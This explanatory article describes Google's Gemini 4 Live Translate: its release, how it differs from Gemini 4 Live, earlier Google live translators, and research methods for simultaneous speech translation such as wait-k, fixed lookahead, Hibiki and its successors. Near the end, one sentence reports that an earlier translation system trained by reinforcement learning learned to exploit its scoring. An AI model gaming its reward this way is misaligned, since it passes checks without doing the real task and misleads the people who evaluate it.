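# Gemini 4 Live Translate, Google's real-time speech translation model

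## What is Gemini 4 Live Translate?

Gemini 4 Live Translate is an AI model from Google that translates speech into spoken words in another language while the original speaker is still talking. Google released it on 2 December 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026), a post on Google's blog, announced it alongside Gemini 4 Live, a voice model meant for spoken conversation. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live And Live Translate* (Free Press Journal, 2026), the translation model supports more than 70 languages, and its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, came out in June 2026.

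One of Google's demonstrations translates a Chicago sightseeing boat tour from English into Hindi; GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reproduces a frame from it. According to Aubard's *Google Translate accélère la traduction en direct avec Gemini 4* (2026), a Hindi-speaking passenger on such a tour would open the "Live translate" tab in the Google Translate phone app, choose the language to listen for (or let the app detect it) and the language of the translation, and hear the translated voice through headphones of any make. The guide speaks as usual, without pausing, so the Hindi voice may still be describing one building when the guide has moved on to the next.

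*Google Translate Just Got Faster on iPhone With Gemini 4* (Blake, 2026) notes that Google brought headphone translation to the iPhone in March 2026, and Aubard dates its arrival in France to the same month. In December, Google replaced the feature's original model with Gemini 4 Live Translate.

### The basic terms

Speech-to-speech translation turns speech in one language into speech in another, whatever the steps in between. The input language is called the source language (English in the boat example), and the output language is called the target language (Hindi). English to Hindi and Hindi to English are separate tasks, and a system may do one better than the other.

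Turn-based translation starts only after the speaker has stopped. A guest at a hotel desk asks in Korean whether breakfast costs extra, and the phone then speaks the question in English. The receptionist answers, and the phone speaks the answer in Korean. This works well for short exchanges, and has the advantage that the system has the whole question before it starts translating. On the boat, the guide would have to stop after every few sentences and wait for the Hindi, so a forty-minute tour would last about eighty minutes.

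Gemini 4 Live Translate is a simultaneous translator, which means it starts speaking the translation while the speaker is still talking, much as a conference interpreter does. In June, Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* contrasted the 3.5 model with "turn by turn systems" that wait for the speaker to finish. Simultaneous translation is difficult because the model must start translating a sentence before the speaker finishes it. English and Hindi make a good test because their word order differs. An English speaker says "the architect built this tower", while the usual Hindi order is closer to "the architect this tower built". Free Press Journal lists English and Hindi among the pairs for which Google reports better accuracy than before.

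A cascade translates speech using a chain of separate systems that transcribe it, translate the text and read the result aloud. On the boat, a speech recogniser would write down "we are now passing the old pier", a text translator would turn that line into Hindi, and a speech synthesiser would read the Hindi out. Engineers can improve each system separately and read the intermediate text to see where something went wrong. But each system can pass its mistakes on to the next. If the recogniser writes "peer" for "pier", the text translator cannot check the audio, and the passenger may hear the Hindi word for a nobleman. Plain text also omits the guide's tone of voice, so the synthesiser cannot reproduce it unless the system conveys it some other way.

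A direct model is a single model that turns audio into translated audio. Google Research's *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* describes one that builds on AudioLM, an earlier Google framework for generating sound. The model processes a continuous stream of audio and controls the timing of its own output. In Google Research's example, it translates spoken Spanish into spoken English in a voice modelled on the original speaker's.

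Both cascades and direct models can translate either turn by turn or simultaneously. A cascade can run simultaneously if its components pass along fragments instead of finished sentences, and a direct model can be built to wait for silence before translating.

Gemini 4 Live Translate appears to be a direct model. It is a single model that takes in audio and returns audio. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), Google DeepMind's technical summary for its predecessor, places the earlier model in a series of "natively multimodal" models, which process sound and images themselves, without a separate system that first converts everything to text. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because a model with these inputs and outputs could still form some written version of the sentence along the way.

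### Gemini 4 Live is a different model

Gemini 4 Live Translate is the model that now translates speech when someone presses the "Live translate" button in the Google Translate app. Google released it on 2 December with the similarly named Gemini 4 Live, which handles spoken conversations with users of the Gemini app, Google's general assistant. Developers reach both models through the Gemini Live API, Google's interface for streaming audio to a model and receiving audio back.

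Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate do very different jobs. *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, Google's developer guide from the time of the 3.5 model, compares the conversational kind of model to an assistant, which takes turns with the user, reasons and carries out actions on the user's behalf. It compares the translation model to an interpreter. Suppose a passenger asks in English, "When does the next boat leave?" Gemini 4 Live should answer the question, perhaps after looking up a timetable. Gemini 4 Live Translate, with Hindi as its target language, should say the question in Hindi and let the listener answer. Answering the question itself would be a mistake, even if the answer were correct.

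Gemini 4 Live accepts images, video and text as well as sound, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live* (2026), an entry in a directory of software and IT services. A user can point a phone camera at a building and ask what it is. Gemini 4 Live Translate accepts only audio, so when a guide says "the green one, behind the bridge", it has to translate the words without seeing the scene.

Google has also given the conversational model, Gemini 4 Live, features that an interpreter has little use for. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* that developers can adjust how much the model reasons before it replies. The model can also watch a live camera or screen feed and alert the user when something changes. Other additions apply to both models, including more than 2,000 preset voices for developers.

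The 0.39-second figure that dominated coverage of the launch belongs to Gemini 4 Live, the conversational model, as GeekRadar and Aubard each point out. It does not measure translation. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave the figure in a post that Free Press Journal quotes, listing it as the model's "TTFA", or time to first audio, which is the wait before a spoken reply begins. He called the model more than three times as fast as its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live, which took more than a second. Free Press Journal distinguishes Gemini 4 Live from Live Translate in its text, but its headline names both and advertises "3x Faster AI Voice Responses", so a hurried reader could easily attribute the speed to the translator.

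The two waits aren't comparable because they start at different points. In a conversation, the wait people notice starts when they finish their question, by which time the model has received all of it. GeekRadar explains that Google times its translator from the moment the original speaker starts. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a speaker says one word in 0.39 seconds, so a translator that began that early would have to start its Hindi sentence after hearing only "The" or "On". Google says the translation model starts in under two seconds, down from more than three. Blake adds that this is the wait for the first translated audio, not for a whole sentence.

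At launch, Google also reported that the conversational model scored 79.6 per cent on Tau Voice v2, a benchmark of multi-step tasks carried out by voice, against 65.1 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Live. This benchmark measures how well an assistant completes tasks, so translation quality has to be tested separately.

Before December, Google's conversational and translation models had different version numbers. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of Google's published summaries of how it designed and evaluated its models, lists the conversational model under Gemini 3.8 Audio, dated September 2026, and the translation model under Gemini 3.5 Audio, dated August. For the new generation, Google gave both models the same number, the same release date and a single model card, under the name Gemini 4 Audio, which made some confusion between them likely.

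### Specification and base model

TrustList reports the contents of the Gemini 4 Audio card in two entries, one on the conversational model and one titled *Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). The table compares the details in these entries and gives the start times Google announced.

| | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Translating speech as the person speaks | Spoken conversation and tasks |
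| Input | Audio | Audio, images, video, text |
| Output | Audio, text | Audio, text |
| Context window | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Base model | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro, with extra abilities from Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| Previous version | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 3.8 Live |
| Start time | Under 2 seconds from the start of the original speech | 0.39 seconds to the first audio of a reply |

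Such models count text and audio in tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an audio token is a short slice of sound. The context window is the amount of material the model can take into account at one time. It lets a translation model use a name or topic from early in the tour to help interpret an ambiguous word later. The output limit caps how much the model can produce.

Neither limit seems new. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live translate*, the developer documentation for the predecessor, lists limits of 131,072 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens. These equal 128K and 64K when K means 1,024, so the round figures for the Gemini 4 model are probably the same limits. If so, Google improved speed and accuracy without raising the model's token limits.

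The text output is most likely a transcript, because Google describes the 3.5 model's outputs as translated speech and a transcript, and the new model also returns audio and text. According to the same documentation, the 3.5 model lacked function calling (the ability to operate other software), search, code execution and "thinking", Google's term for reasoning at length before a reply. Gemini 4 Live Translate may lack them too, since an interpreter doesn't need them and extended reasoning would add delay.

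The surprising entry in the table is the base model, the larger, general model that a developer adapts for a special purpose. TrustList lists Gemini 3 Pro as the main base of both voice models, even though the product has "Gemini 4" in its name. Google DeepMind's index dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, more than a year before the translation model came out, and by October 2026 the index already included a model called Gemini 4 Argon.

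There is no strong reason to doubt the report, although it relies on a second-hand account of the card. Google's audio models have drawn on the Gemini 3 family before. Google DeepMind's card for the 3.5 translator describes it as an addition to the Gemini 3 series. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a conversational model from March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the known limitations, which makes most sense if the two models are closely related. An older base model also matters less for a translator than for an assistant. Gemini 4 Live has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so without a search it may give outdated answers about anything later. A translator gets its content from the speaker, so an old cutoff should cause problems mainly with newer names and expressions.

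TrustList records only one difference in ancestry between the two models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which its name suggests is part of the newer family, contributed abilities to the conversational model, but the entry for Gemini 4 Live Translate lists no such contribution. This suggests that the "4" marks the generation of the release, and that results for other Gemini 4 models may not apply to the translator.

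## What did Google's earlier live translators do?

Before June 2026, Google's video-calling service, Meet, and its Translate app had very different live translators. Meet handled six languages, always translating to or from English, and imitated the speaker's voice. The Translate app covered more than 70 languages, but it worked on a phone, for a single listener or for two people talking face to face. Google set out to serve both products with one model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, the direct predecessor of Gemini 4 Live Translate.

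### Speech translation in Google Meet

Google announced speech translation for Meet in May 2025 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Android Authority reported that the beta began rolling out the same day. It was open to subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra, two paid consumer plans, and translated only between English and Spanish. Meet could already show translated captions, and the new feature added translated speech. In an example from 9to5Google's *Google Meet adding real-time speech interpreter, consumer beta today*, one person speaks Spanish and the other hears English that keeps the speaker's voice, intonation and emotion.

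*How AI made Meet's language translation possible* (McHugh-Johnson, 2025) reports that engineers expected Google Meet's speech translation to take perhaps five years to build, but it took about two. Earlier systems were cascades, which often delayed the translation by 10 to 20 seconds. Anyone who asked a question would wait an extra 20 to 40 seconds for the answer, because both the question and the reply were delayed. Google instead used a direct model, based on work published by Google Research, that starts producing audio almost as soon as it receives any. Huib Kleinhout, who leads product management for audio quality, told McHugh-Johnson that a delay of two to three seconds was "sort of a sweet spot", because faster translations were hard to understand and slower ones didn't suit natural conversation.

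In September 2025 Google added French, German, Italian and Portuguese. German was harder than the other three because its grammar and idioms differ more from those of the languages the team had found easy. The model translated most idioms literally. For example, a German who says something "is not my beer" means it is none of their business, but a literal translation would puzzle an English speaker.

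Businesses had to wait longer. Only those in a limited alpha programme could use the feature until 27 January 2026, when it became generally available on selected plans of Workspace, Google's paid office suite (Google, 2026). The translated voice plays over the original speech, and because it keeps each speaker's tone, participants can tell who is talking without reading captions.

However, Meet could only translate to or from English, so a French speaker and an Italian speaker could not use the feature to talk to each other in their own languages. Meet also allowed only one language pair per meeting. If a call between offices in London, Madrid and Paris used English and Spanish, the Paris office had to follow in one of those languages. People using Meet's conference room hardware could hear translations, but Meet did not translate what they said.

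The feature reached Meet's Android and iOS apps only in April 2026, with the same five languages and the same limit of one language pair (Google, 2026). It was still in beta in May, according to Google's help page *Learn about Speech Translation*, and did not work in live streams or recordings.

### Headphone translation in the Translate app

In August 2025 Google added a "Live translate" mode for conversations to its Translate app. Two people chose their languages and took turns speaking, and the app read each translation aloud and showed a transcript in both languages. It supported more than 70 languages and used pauses in the conversation to help it switch between the two being spoken. The mode suited short exchanges better than lectures. Slator's *Google Translate Improves AI Live Speech Translation Feature* lists the United States, India and Mexico as the first countries to get the mode.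 The same month, Google's Pixel 10 phones gained a separate feature that translates phone calls on the device, in each speaker's voice.

On 12 December 2025, Google released a beta in the Google Translate app that played live translations through any headphones. Google had previously reserved live speech translation for its own Pixel Buds earphones, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Translate is bringing real-time translations powered by Gemini to your headphones*. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, suggested using the beta for a conversation, a lecture abroad or a foreign film. It ran only on Android phones in the United States, Mexico and India until the wider release in March 2026.

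The beta drew on Gemini 2.5 native audio, a model that takes in and produces sound itself. Xu and Sainath, in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, describe two modes:

- In continuous listening, the app translated everything it heard into one target language. A visitor at a market could leave the headphones in and hear the traders around her in English, even if some spoke Hindi and others Punjabi.
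- In two-way conversation, the app translated between two languages and changed the output language according to who was speaking.

The two-way mode translated simultaneously in one direction and in turns in the other. In Xu and Sainath's example of an English speaker talking with a Hindi speaker, the English speaker hears the translation in the headphones in real time, but the phone plays the Hindi aloud only "when you're done speaking". This arrangement has a practical advantage, because the speaker and the translation would both be hard to follow if they overlapped.

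In the beta, the app could already identify the language it heard and start translating without the user naming it, which helps a traveller who doesn't recognise the language. The model also filtered out background noise and preserved the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch.

Google said the app covered more than 70 languages and 2,000 language pairs. Seventy languages make 2,415 possible pairs, so the app could apparently translate directly between most of its languages, whereas Meet always needed English. The "nearly 20 languages" in Yao's announcement refers to an upgrade to written translation that Google released the same day.

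### Gemini 3.5 Live Translate

Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on 9 June 2026. Users of the Translate app got it worldwide on Android and iOS, developers got a public preview through the Gemini Live API, and some business customers were to get a private preview in Meet that month. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, called the release one of Google's broadest single-day launches for a translation product.

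Google's main technical claim was that the model translates continuously, staying "just a few seconds behind" the speaker. Waiting for more context improves the translation but lengthens the delay, so the model has to balance the two. For people listening through headphones, the change was probably incremental, since Google had already described the December beta as streaming. It was a bigger step for developers, who could now build simultaneous translation into their own apps. Companies such as LiveKit and Agora, which supply infrastructure for streaming live audio, connected their platforms to the model so that developers would not have to build their own.

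The model automatically detected more than 70 languages, and users didn't have to change any settings when a speaker switched between them. On Android, Google added a "listening mode" that played the translation through the phone's earpiece. A tourist without headphones could hold the phone to her ear, as if on a call, and hear a Spanish guide in English without disturbing the group. All the audio carried SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark, which lets software identify the voice as AI-generated.

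Google promised the biggest improvements for Meet, where it would raise the number of languages from five to more than 70, drop the requirement that one side be English, and allow over 2,000 language combinations in a single meeting. In a call between offices in London, Madrid and Paris, each office could then speak its own language and hear the other two translated.

But few Meet users had this in the summer of 2026, because the private preview was only for selected business customers, with a wider release due later in the year. In August, Google's *Learn about Speech Translation* still listed only the original five languages alongside English, with a limit of 90 minutes of translation per meeting. According to the page, the standard instructions would not work for people whose employer or school was in a speech translation alpha programme. That programme may have been the preview of the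 new model, though Google did not name the model there.

Google DeepMind listed other weaknesses of the 3.5 model in its technical summary that August. The translated voice could change after a long pause, and when several people spoke in quick succession, the model could keep using one voice for all of them. It detected languages less reliably when speakers had non-native accents, when the languages were similar, or when speakers switched quickly between languages. Some background noise still got through the filter.

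Google soon regarded 3.5 Live Translate as ready for regular commercial use. Google DeepMind's product page *Live dialogue* listed the model's status as "General Availability" by the time the page included the conversational model from September 2026.

### Grab's trial with drivers and travellers

The most detailed account of the 3.5 model in use comes from Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia. In Grab's example, a traveller lands in Bangkok and books a ride, and the driver calls to confirm where to meet, but they share no language. Travellers and drivers make more than 10 million voice calls a month through Grab. Google and Grab both quote this figure, which counts all such calls, not only those the model has translated.

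The other models Grab had tried were often slow, covered too few Southeast Asian languages and sounded flat. Grab found the 3.5 model promising because of its low delay, range of languages and more natural rhythm and pitch. Automatic language detection also mattered because people in the region often mix languages such as Malay, English and Chinese in everyday conversation.

Even so, Grab's engineers had to build a good deal of software around the model:

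- To shorten the wait at the start of a call, the app allocates memory and loads code before the conversation begins.
- A filter removes silence and background noise, so that the system works only on speech.
- A playback manager discards old or delayed audio and speeds up or slows down the rest to keep pace with the conversation.
- The app has no fixed turns, so either person can interrupt.
- The call screen shows a written transcript next to the spoken translation.

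This list is evidence of what the model could not do alone. Google advertised the 3.5 model as robust to noise, yet Grab still added a noise filter. The playback manager suggests that translated speech sometimes fell behind the call, whether because of the model, the network or the app. Discarding late audio solves that problem but can lose information. If the driver says "I'm at gate four, next to the pharmacy" and the app drops the last part, the traveller misses a landmark, though she may be able to recover it from the transcript.

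Grab wrote that the feature was "starting to work seamlessly", but it gave no figures for delay, accuracy or completed pickups. It aimed to offer users a first version by the second half of 2026. PPC Land also described the project as a test. The trial shows that a large company thought the model worth building on, but it gives little evidence of how often drivers and travellers understood each other.

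### What Gemini 4 Live Translate kept and what Google improved

Much of what users see in Gemini 4 Live Translate is older than the model. Google introduced the "Live translate" button in August 2025 and translation through any headphones in December 2025. In June 2026, it made continuous translation in the app available worldwide and added access through the Gemini Live API. Google still says "more than 70" languages are supported, as it did for the app in August 2025, although the languages included may have changed.

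Google says Gemini 4 Live Translate starts sooner, translates more accurately and has a better voice than the 3.5 model. But GeekRadar points out that in Google's own test, individual words reach the listener later on average than they did with the 3.5 model. According to McNeal, Google also claims that the voice stays consistent, which would address the 3.5 model's shifting voices.

GeekRadar reports that Google also improved how the app handles echo. When a phone plays a translation through its loudspeaker, its microphone can pick up the translated voice, and the app may then try to translate its own output. McNeal lists speakers and wearables among the devices that should benefit. The improvement matters most in two-way conversation, where one person usually listens to the phone's loudspeaker.

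The table sets out the generations in order of release.

| Date | Translator | Type of system | Languages | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (beta); January 2026 (general release to businesses) | Meet speech translation | Direct model, simultaneous | English to and from Spanish; French, German, Italian and Portuguese from September 2025 | Google Meet |
| August 2025 | "Live translate" conversation mode | Conversation mode that uses pauses to switch languages | More than 70 | Translate app |
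| December 2025 | Headphone beta on Gemini 2.5 native audio | Native audio model; simultaneous in the headphones, turn-based from the phone's loudspeaker | More than 70, in 2,000 pairs | Translate app on Android in three countries; iPhone and more countries from March 2026 |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Native audio model, simultaneous | More than 70, in over 2,000 pairs | Translate app, Gemini Live API, private preview in Meet |
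| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Apparently a direct model, simultaneous | More than 70 | Translate app, Gemini Live API, Meet for Google AI subscribers, smart glasses |

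## How can a model translate speech before the sentence is finished?

A simultaneous translator must repeatedly choose between listening to more of the original and speaking the next piece of the translation. Listening gives it more context but puts it further behind the speaker. It can keep up by speaking sooner, but then it may have to guess at something the speaker hasn't said yet, and it can't take back words the listener has already heard. Researchers call the two options READ and WRITE, and the rule for choosing between them a policy. The difficulty of the choice depends largely on word order.

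### Late verbs in German and Hindi

In German, "The architect built this tower" is "Der Architekt hat diesen Turm gebaut", literally "the architect has this tower built". The verb that carries the meaning comes last, so until then the sentence could still end in "entworfen" (designed) or "abgerissen" (demolished). In English, the verb is the third word. A translator that has heard "Der Architekt hat diesen Turm" can safely say "The architect", but then must wait or guess. This word order is common in German because the perfect is the usual past tense in conversation, and subordinate clauses also put the verb at the end.

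When translating from English into Hindi, the translator hears the verb before it has to say it. "The architect built this tower" becomes "vastukar ne yah minar banai", or "architect [*ne*] this tower built". The translator has to remember "built" while it says "this tower", but it doesn't have to guess the verb. Hearing the verb early also helps it decide whether to say *ne*, which marks the person who did something. Hindi uses *ne* in the past tense with verbs like "build" but not with verbs like "go".

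English is harder to translate into Hindi mid-sentence when the speaker adds a phrase at the end. In "The architect built this tower after the fire", Hindi normally puts "after the fire" before the verb. A translator that has already said "banai" ("built") can only add the phrase after it, which is acceptable in casual speech but less natural. To use the normal order, it would have to hold back most of the Hindi until the English sentence ended.

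### The wait-k rule

The simplest policy is to stay a fixed number of words behind the speaker. *STACL* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2018), a paper mostly by researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu, calls this policy wait-k. The translator hears k words, says one, hears one more, says another, and so on. If the original sentence has n words, the translator produces word t of the translation after hearing min(k + t − 1, n) words. The minimum caps the count at n, so once the sentence has ended, the translator produces the remaining words without waiting.

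The table applies wait-2 to the tower sentence, from German into English and from English into Hindi.

| Word t | German heard so far | English word due | English heard so far | Hindi word due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Der Architekt | The | The architect | vastukar (architect) |
| 2 | Der Architekt hat | architect | The architect built | ne |
| 3 | Der Architekt hat diesen | **built** (not heard yet) | The architect built this | yah (this) |
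| 4 | Der Architekt hat diesen Turm | this | The architect built this tower | minar (tower) |
| 5 | Der Architekt hat diesen Turm gebaut | tower | The architect built this tower | banai (built) |

Every word in the Hindi column is due after the translator has heard the source words it needs. In the English column, "built" is due after four German words, but the German verb is the sixth. Raising k to 4 solves this, since 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. But if the guide says "Der Architekt hat diesen Turm nach dem großen Brand von 1871 abgerissen" (the architect demolished this tower after the great fire of 1871), the verb is the twelfth word, so k would have to be 10. At 150 words a minute, the listener would wait four seconds for "The", and just as long at the start of every other sentence, even those that didn't need the delay.

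An ordinary translation model learns from complete sentences. Ma and colleagues instead trained theirs to predict each word of the translation from only the part of the original it would have received by then, which meant guessing when the corresponding word had not yet arrived. One of their examples is a Chinese sentence with the word order "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". With k set to 2, the model produced "met" after receiving only "Bush president in Moscow". This was a good guess because the training data contained many sentences about someone in a capital city who met someone else.

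This training mattered most when k was small. Ma and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches human translations. From Chinese into English, a model trained for wait-1 scored 34.1, while a model trained on full sentences and then made to follow wait-1 scored 21.8. When k was 9, the models scored 41.0 and 39.9, close to the 43.2 of a model that waited for the whole sentence.

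But the guesses were often wrong. Bilingual judges checked 100 examples in each direction. From German into English at k = 3, the model guessed ahead in 44 per cent of sentences, and only 26 per cent of the guessed words were correct. At k = 7, it guessed in 8 per cent of sentences and got 60 per cent of the words right. From English into German it guessed less often, in 28 per cent of sentences at k = 3 and 2 per cent at k = 5. Ma and colleagues explain that the verb is usually shorter than its object, so a system translating into a verb-final order normally has the verb by the time it needs it. They didn't test Hindi, but the same reasoning should apply.

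Wrong predictions are dangerous because they can sound fluent. In one test, the wait-3 model translated a Chinese sentence saying that US authorities felt concerned about the case of a missing Saudi reporter, and it correctly predicted "concerned". When the researchers changed the last word to "dissatisfied", the model still produced "very concerned" because it had translated that part before the last word arrived. A wait-5 model translated the changed sentence correctly.

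For some sentences, no reasonable k is large enough. One English sentence described the largest fire in the health system "since the founding of new China". Chinese puts that phrase near the beginning, so the wait-3 model had to produce a time period before receiving one, and it output "in recent years". A listener would have no reason to doubt that translation. Ma and colleagues concluded that a good policy should wait until the very end of such a sentence, which a fixed rule can't do without delaying the translation of all the others.

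Wait-k has another problem when the translation is longer than the original. An English translation has about 1.25 words for each Chinese word, so a translator that says one word for every word it hears falls steadily further behind. When a 20-word Chinese sentence ends, a wait-3 translator still has eight English words to say. Ma and colleagues added a "catch-up" version that produces five English words for every four Chinese ones. This is easy with text on a screen, but a spoken translation can only catch up by talking faster or using fewer words.

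### Learning when to wait

A learned policy can wait longer for some words than for others. With the six-word German sentence, it would listen to "Der Architekt", say "The architect", listen until "gebaut" and then say "built this tower". If both languages are spoken at 150 words a minute, the translation pauses for about 0.8 seconds in the middle. With the twelve-word sentence, the pause grows to about three seconds, but the listener hears the right verb and other sentences are no slower.

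Researchers first did this with two models. In a 2017 system that Ma and colleagues describe, one model translated, and a second learned by trial and error when the first should read or write. Ma and colleagues rebuilt the system for comparison and found its training "extremely brittle". The system also tended to read several words and then write several, so the translation came in bursts.

Newer systems can build the choice between waiting and translating into the translation model. Hikari, which translates speech into text, has a WAIT token in its vocabulary. At each step the model predicts the next token. If the token is a word, the model writes it, and if it is WAIT, the model takes in more audio. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026), which introduced Hikari, reports that it had the lowest delay of the systems compared when translating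 from English into German and Russian. Its quality was competitive, although some of the other systems were up to 38 times its size.

### Google's published system

In November 2025, Google Research published a fairly detailed account of the direct model behind Google Meet's original speech translation and a feature on Pixel 10 phones. The model is an earlier real-time translator, and Gemini 4 Live Translate may build on its technology.

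A direct model needs training examples in which someone speaks one language and a second voice translates at the right moments. Recordings like this are scarce, so Google made its own:

1. Google collected speech, some of it generated by computer, and kept clips with a single speaker and an acceptable noise level.
2. A speech recogniser transcribed each clip, and an alignment program worked out when the speaker said each word. Google discarded clips where this failed.
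3. A text translator translated the transcript, and automatic filters removed poor translations.
4. Another alignment step matched the words of the transcript with the words of the translation.
5. A speech synthesiser read the translation aloud in a voice modelled on the original speaker's.
6. A last alignment step recorded when the synthetic voice said each translated word.

For the tower sentence, these steps would show that the German speaker said "gebaut" at, say, 2.2 seconds, that "gebaut" corresponds to "built", and that the synthetic voice said "built" at 0.9 seconds. Google combined the three alignments to match stretches of the two recordings, and used the result to guide training. It removed examples whose translations didn't meet its delay requirements. Although Google Research doesn't say so, this filtering may have removed sentences with very late verbs, which would have left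 the model with little practice on the sentences that are hardest to translate live.

Google made the training data with a cascade, the type of system that the direct model replaces, using steps that include speech recognition, text translation and speech synthesis. Unlike a live translator, this cascade could process finished recordings without a time limit. But the direct model would have learned from any mistranslation that got past the filters.

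#### From sound to tokens

The model works on tokens rather than raw sound. A codec, a program that compresses and restores audio, turns each slice of speech into a stack of tokens. The first token roughly describes the sound, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. The codec can rebuild the audio from their sum. Google Research says 16 tokens are usually enough to represent 100 milliseconds in high quality, or 160 tokens per second of speech. Using fewer tokens would reduce computation but make the voice sound worse.

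The translator has two parts. A streaming encoder summarises the last ten seconds of the original speech, or about 25 words at an ordinary pace. A streaming decoder predicts the next slice of translated audio from this summary and from what it has already produced. It predicts the rough tokens first and the finer ones afterwards, then the codec turns them into sound and the process repeats for the next slice. If the speaker hasn't yet said enough, the decoder should output silence for that slice.

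Although the model translates speech directly, its decoder also produces a text token along with the audio tokens, which helps it choose the right sounds. The text also lets Google's engineers score the translation without first running a speech recogniser on the output. Similarly, Hikari translated worse and more slowly when its developers stopped training it to transcribe the original speech as well.

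#### Why the delay is about two seconds

The two-second delay is a setting Google chose. During training, engineers shift the correct translated audio later by a fixed amount, which they call the lookahead. A two-second lookahead moves the whole translation two seconds later, so the model always has two more seconds of the original to draw on, or five words at 150 words a minute. In this respect the method resembles wait-k, with the wait measured in seconds.

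Google Research tested different lookaheads for Spanish and English and found that longer ones improved translation but made conversation harder. It settled on two seconds as suitable for most languages, in line with the two to three seconds that the Meet team considered comfortable for listeners. It puts the delay of earlier cascades at four to five seconds, while Google's other account of the Meet project gives 10 to 20 seconds. The two accounts may describe different cascades.

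The total delay includes both the lookahead and the time the model takes to compute each slice. Google shortened the computing time by storing the model's numbers less precisely, with 8 or 4 bits each, which makes the arithmetic faster.

A lookahead of five words is enough for the short German sentence, but not for the one about the great fire, where the English verb would need a lookahead of ten. Google Research reported that the model worked well between English and five European languages and that results for Hindi were "promising". It planned to make the lookahead more flexible for languages whose word order differs greatly from English, and expected this to make translations less word-for-word. On Pixel phones, Google used a cascade alongside the direct model to cover more languages.

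### Hibiki and its successors

Hibiki, from the French research laboratory Kyutai, handles the delay differently. It is designed to gather "just enough context" for each piece of the translation (Labiausse, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025, *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation*). Like Google's system, it is a direct model that produces text and audio tokens together. It processes the original and the translation as parallel streams, in 80-millisecond steps.

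Hibiki learned when to speak from the timing of its training examples, and has no separate policy or fixed lookahead. Kyutai set that timing with the help of a text translation model. *NaturalFlow* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The text model receives the original one word at a time and, after each word, gives the probability of the next word of the translation. In the tower example, "built" would have a modest probability after "Der Architekt hat diesen Turm", because many other verbs could still follow, and the probability would jump at "gebaut". The jump marks the point at which a translator has heard enough to say "built". Kyutai then added silence to the translated speech so that no word came before the point marked for it, and Hibiki learned to imitate the result.

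These silences became Hibiki's main weakness. The model starts speaking as soon as it has heard enough to translate, then often has to stop and wait for more. Lee and colleagues cite research on human interpreters in which listeners judged a halting translation less accurate, even when its content was the same.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, NaturalFlow, is a version of Hibiki that fills the gaps with longer wording. Where Hibiki said "scored during the playoffs", with pauses on either side, NaturalFlow could say "awarded during the championship phase". The model hears more of the original while it says the longer phrase. To train it, they had Hibiki translate each clip 32 times, measured the silence in each version, and taught the model to prefer some versions to others. They took the preferred versions from the fifth just behind those with the least silence, because a model that learned from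 the least silent ones would keep talking at the expense of the meaning.

Lee and colleagues compared four systems translating French recordings from the European Parliament into English. Seamless is a family of translation models from Meta, and StreamSpeech is another research system. A speech recogniser transcribed each spoken translation before the researchers calculated its BLEU score.

| System | Wait before the translation starts | BLEU | Share of silence |
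|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpeech | 1.31 seconds | 7.06 | 36% |
| Seamless | 2.67 seconds | 19.74 | 27% |
| NaturalFlow | 2.70 seconds | 17.40 | 10% |
| Hibiki | 3.23 seconds | 19.18 | 12% |

The original French speech contained 6 per cent silence, so Hibiki and NaturalFlow both came much closer to a human speaker than the other two did. StreamSpeech started first and translated by far the worst, which fits the idea that starting earlier leads to more mistakes. But the systems differ in many other ways, and Hibiki waited longer than Seamless without scoring higher. NaturalFlow's smoother speech came with lower translation scores than Hibiki's, by almost two points here and by five on a set of short clips (25.3 against 30.3). Lee and colleagues still call its quality competitive, and the listeners in their study preferred its translations. The comparison is a weak test of how the systems handle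 late verbs, because French and English have similar word order.

German is harder for Hibiki's method because the word-by-word alignment depends on rules of thumb that don't suit every language equally well. Its successor, Hibiki-Zero, doesn't need that alignment. In *Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation Without Aligned Data* (2026), Labiausse and colleagues first train it on translation pairs matched only sentence by sentence, so that it translates accurately but late. They then reduce the delay with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various outputs and is trained to favor those that score well. According to *SimPOTrans* (2026), which proposes a rival method, the program compares what the model has said so far with what it should have said by then at several points during the speech, so both delays and errors lower the score.

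Labiausse and colleagues report the best results to date in accuracy, delay, naturalness and voice similarity in translating four languages into English. They could add a new source language with less than 1,000 hours of speech. *SimPOTrans* objects that Hibiki-Zero still needs some rough timing information, and that an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning was unstable and learned to exploit its scoring, so the brittleness Ma and colleagues encountered in 2018 hasn't entirely gone away.

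### How the voice carries over

When someone says "*This* tower survived the fire", the stress on "this" implies that other towers didn't. A direct model can pick up this stress because it receives the audio, not a transcript.

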